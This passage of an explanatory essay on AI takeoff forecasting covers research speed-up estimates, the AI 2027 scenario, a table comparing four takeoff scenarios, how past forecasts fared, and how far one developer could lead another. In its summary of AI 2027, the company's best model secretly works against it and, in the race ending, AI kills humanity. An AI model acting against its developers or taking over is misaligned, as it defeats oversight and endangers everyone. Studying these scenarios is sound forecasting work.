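Raising the speed-up from 10 to 100 shortens takeoff by only six months, because the higher speed-up helps most near the end, when little time is left. Doubling the pace at the start, with m still at 10, would shorten it by about seven months. Forecasters therefore need to know the pace of research when AI takes over coding at least as much as the pace it eventually reaches. New chips matter most when the speed-up is small. Without them, takeoff lasts more than twice as long in the first row but less than one and a half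 times as long in the last.

Gan took the 18 months as an assumption from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and used it to set the starting pace. The calculation shows how the length of takeoff responds to changes in its causes, but it can't show that 18 months is right.

### Four scenarios

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to turn such estimates into a story. It describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, month by month. Kokotajlo and his colleagues wanted to be as concrete as possible, even though this meant depicting only one of many possible futures. When they published the scenario, they considered 2027 the most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later.

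In the AI 2027 scenario, AI agents improve gradually in 2025 and 2026, and in early 2027 they become good enough at coding to speed up AI research substantially. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's co-authors, AI then passes the human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. The American government begins to treat AI companies somewhat like defence contractors. China steals the weights of the leading American model and stays nearly level.

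In the autumn of 2027, OpenBrain finds signs that its best model is working against it, and a leak makes this public. The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the company keeps using the model for fear of losing to China, and AI eventually kills humanity. In the "slowdown" ending, the company returns to an older model and builds safer successors. The government also gives OpenBrain most of its American rivals' computing power, which raises the company's share of the world's compute from about 20% to 50%.

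The table compares *AI 2027* with Christiano's slow takeoff, Davidson and Houlden's intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips, and Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as a normal technology.

| Scenario | Leader's compute share | Leader's lead | Peak research speed-up | Duration | What the public has seen by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | About 20%, or 50% after the slowdown | About two months over China and half a year over American rivals | About 50× in September 2027, then higher | About a year from automated coding to superintelligence | A weaker public model, job losses and a leaked warning |
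| Gradual takeoff led by economic growth | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated | Several years, with a four-year doubling of world output before a one-year doubling | An economy already in upheaval |
| Software explosion limited by compute | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated, but 2× to 32× at the start | Probably less than a year for three years of progress | Unstated |
| Slow adoption | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated | Decades | Many AI products and gradual changes in work |

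These scenarios can overlap. A software explosion could give one developer a far better model in 2027 while hospitals and governments took decades to adopt it. A company could also have a short burst of software progress, run out of easy improvements and then depend on economic growth to pay for more chips. The gradual and slow scenarios are mainly about society, while the other two are mainly about what happens inside an AI company, so evidence for one doesn't necessarily count against another.

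### Forecasts against events

*AI 2027* looked too fast at first. Its creators graded their 2025 predictions in early 2026, and AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts actual progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Results varied widely by measure, with AI companies' revenue at about 80% of the predicted level and the boost to research from AI at only 17%.

By November 2026, the same group judged that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. Revenue was also ahead. This grade isn't directly comparable with the group's earlier one, which averaged many measures, including benchmark scores and data centre construction, because it relies on METR's estimate for a single company. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old one. At 1.3, AI itself would be speeding up progress only about 1.2-fold, and the scenario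 would no longer look slow.

The creators' expectations for later years changed even more. Between April and November 2025, Eli Lifland's median for TED-AI moved from 2031 to 2035. In January 2026, HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* reported that the group expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s and to become superintelligent in 2034. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder then moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months. According to thezvi, Lifland's median for a SAR was about 2030 before METR's report and is now 2027.

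Such large changes in both directions show how little the evidence settles, although it is sensible to change a forecast when new evidence arrives. Other forecasters also moved back and forth. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) gives the lack of unusually fast progress in 2025 as a reason to expect full automation of AI research later. Most paths to it before 2028 seemed to require a breakthrough that broke the trend. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood then expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, well below METR's estimate.

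Experts have often underestimated how well AI would do on benchmarks. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of performing at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems did it in July 2025. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of progress and finds the same pattern. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better.

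AI company leaders made the most accurate forecasts in Todd's comparison, though they were a little too optimistic. Anyone who assumed that what the leaders predicted for the next six months would take six to 18 months would have done well. However, the comparison covers a period of unusually fast progress, which favours anyone who predicts fast progress, and company leaders also benefit when investors believe them. Todd's own forecasts were also too slow. He was right that developers could keep improving models through larger training runs, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better agent software, but he underestimated how much capability this would produce by the end of 2026.

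Forecasts of practical effects have more often predicted them too early. Astral Codex Ten notes that the rise in AI propaganda Kokotajlo predicted in 2021 hadn't happened by the time *AI 2027* came out. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google about how their own staff use AI. Real research tasks are messier than benchmark tasks, and the ones AI can reliably complete are much shorter than *AI 2027* or METR's trend implies. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that AI could complete inside OpenAI with an 80% success rate also grew much more slowly than those forecasts predicted.

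Naam's evidence doesn't necessarily contradict METR's. AI could improve twice as fast on benchmarks while its ability to do long, messy projects improves more slowly. Anthropic might also be ahead of the other two companies, and Naam uses little or none of its data because it hasn't published comparable figures. But a takeoff forecast has to predict how well AI will do real research, and if benchmarks exaggerate that, the forecasts for 2027 are probably too early. Still, the benchmark record is a good reason not to assume that AI will need decades to do what it can't do now.

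### One frontier or several

Most of these methods can't be used to estimate how far one developer would pull ahead of another. Davidson's model, GATE and the AI Futures Model each track a single frontier. Trend lines usually connect the best models, whoever made them, and surveys mostly ask when an ability will first appear. In the scenario table, only *AI 2027* gives the leader's compute share and the size of its lead, and those figures are a few people's judgements.

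Each exception covers only part of the question. Dean projects how developers will divide the world's compute, but not how capable their models will be. Gan models several competing labs but assumes they are identical. RAND's simulations follow the gap between two blocs of countries over decades. None combines unequal compute, copying and accelerating research to forecast the gap between, say, OpenAI and Google in 2028.

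Gan's takeoff model can at least show why such a forecast would be useful. Suppose a follower goes through the same takeoff four months after the leader. When the leader reaches TED-AI, the follower has covered 66% of the distance if the research speed-up is 2, 41% if it is 10 and 19% if it is 100. The units are arbitrary, so 41% doesn't mean the follower's AI is 41% as capable. Still, depending on the speed-up, a four-month lead could leave the follower close behind or not far beyond automated coding.

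Theft could change the result just as much. Lifland and colleagues expect that if an American company trains a SAR soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights. That would remove most of a software lead at once, but it wouldn't reduce a lead in chips.
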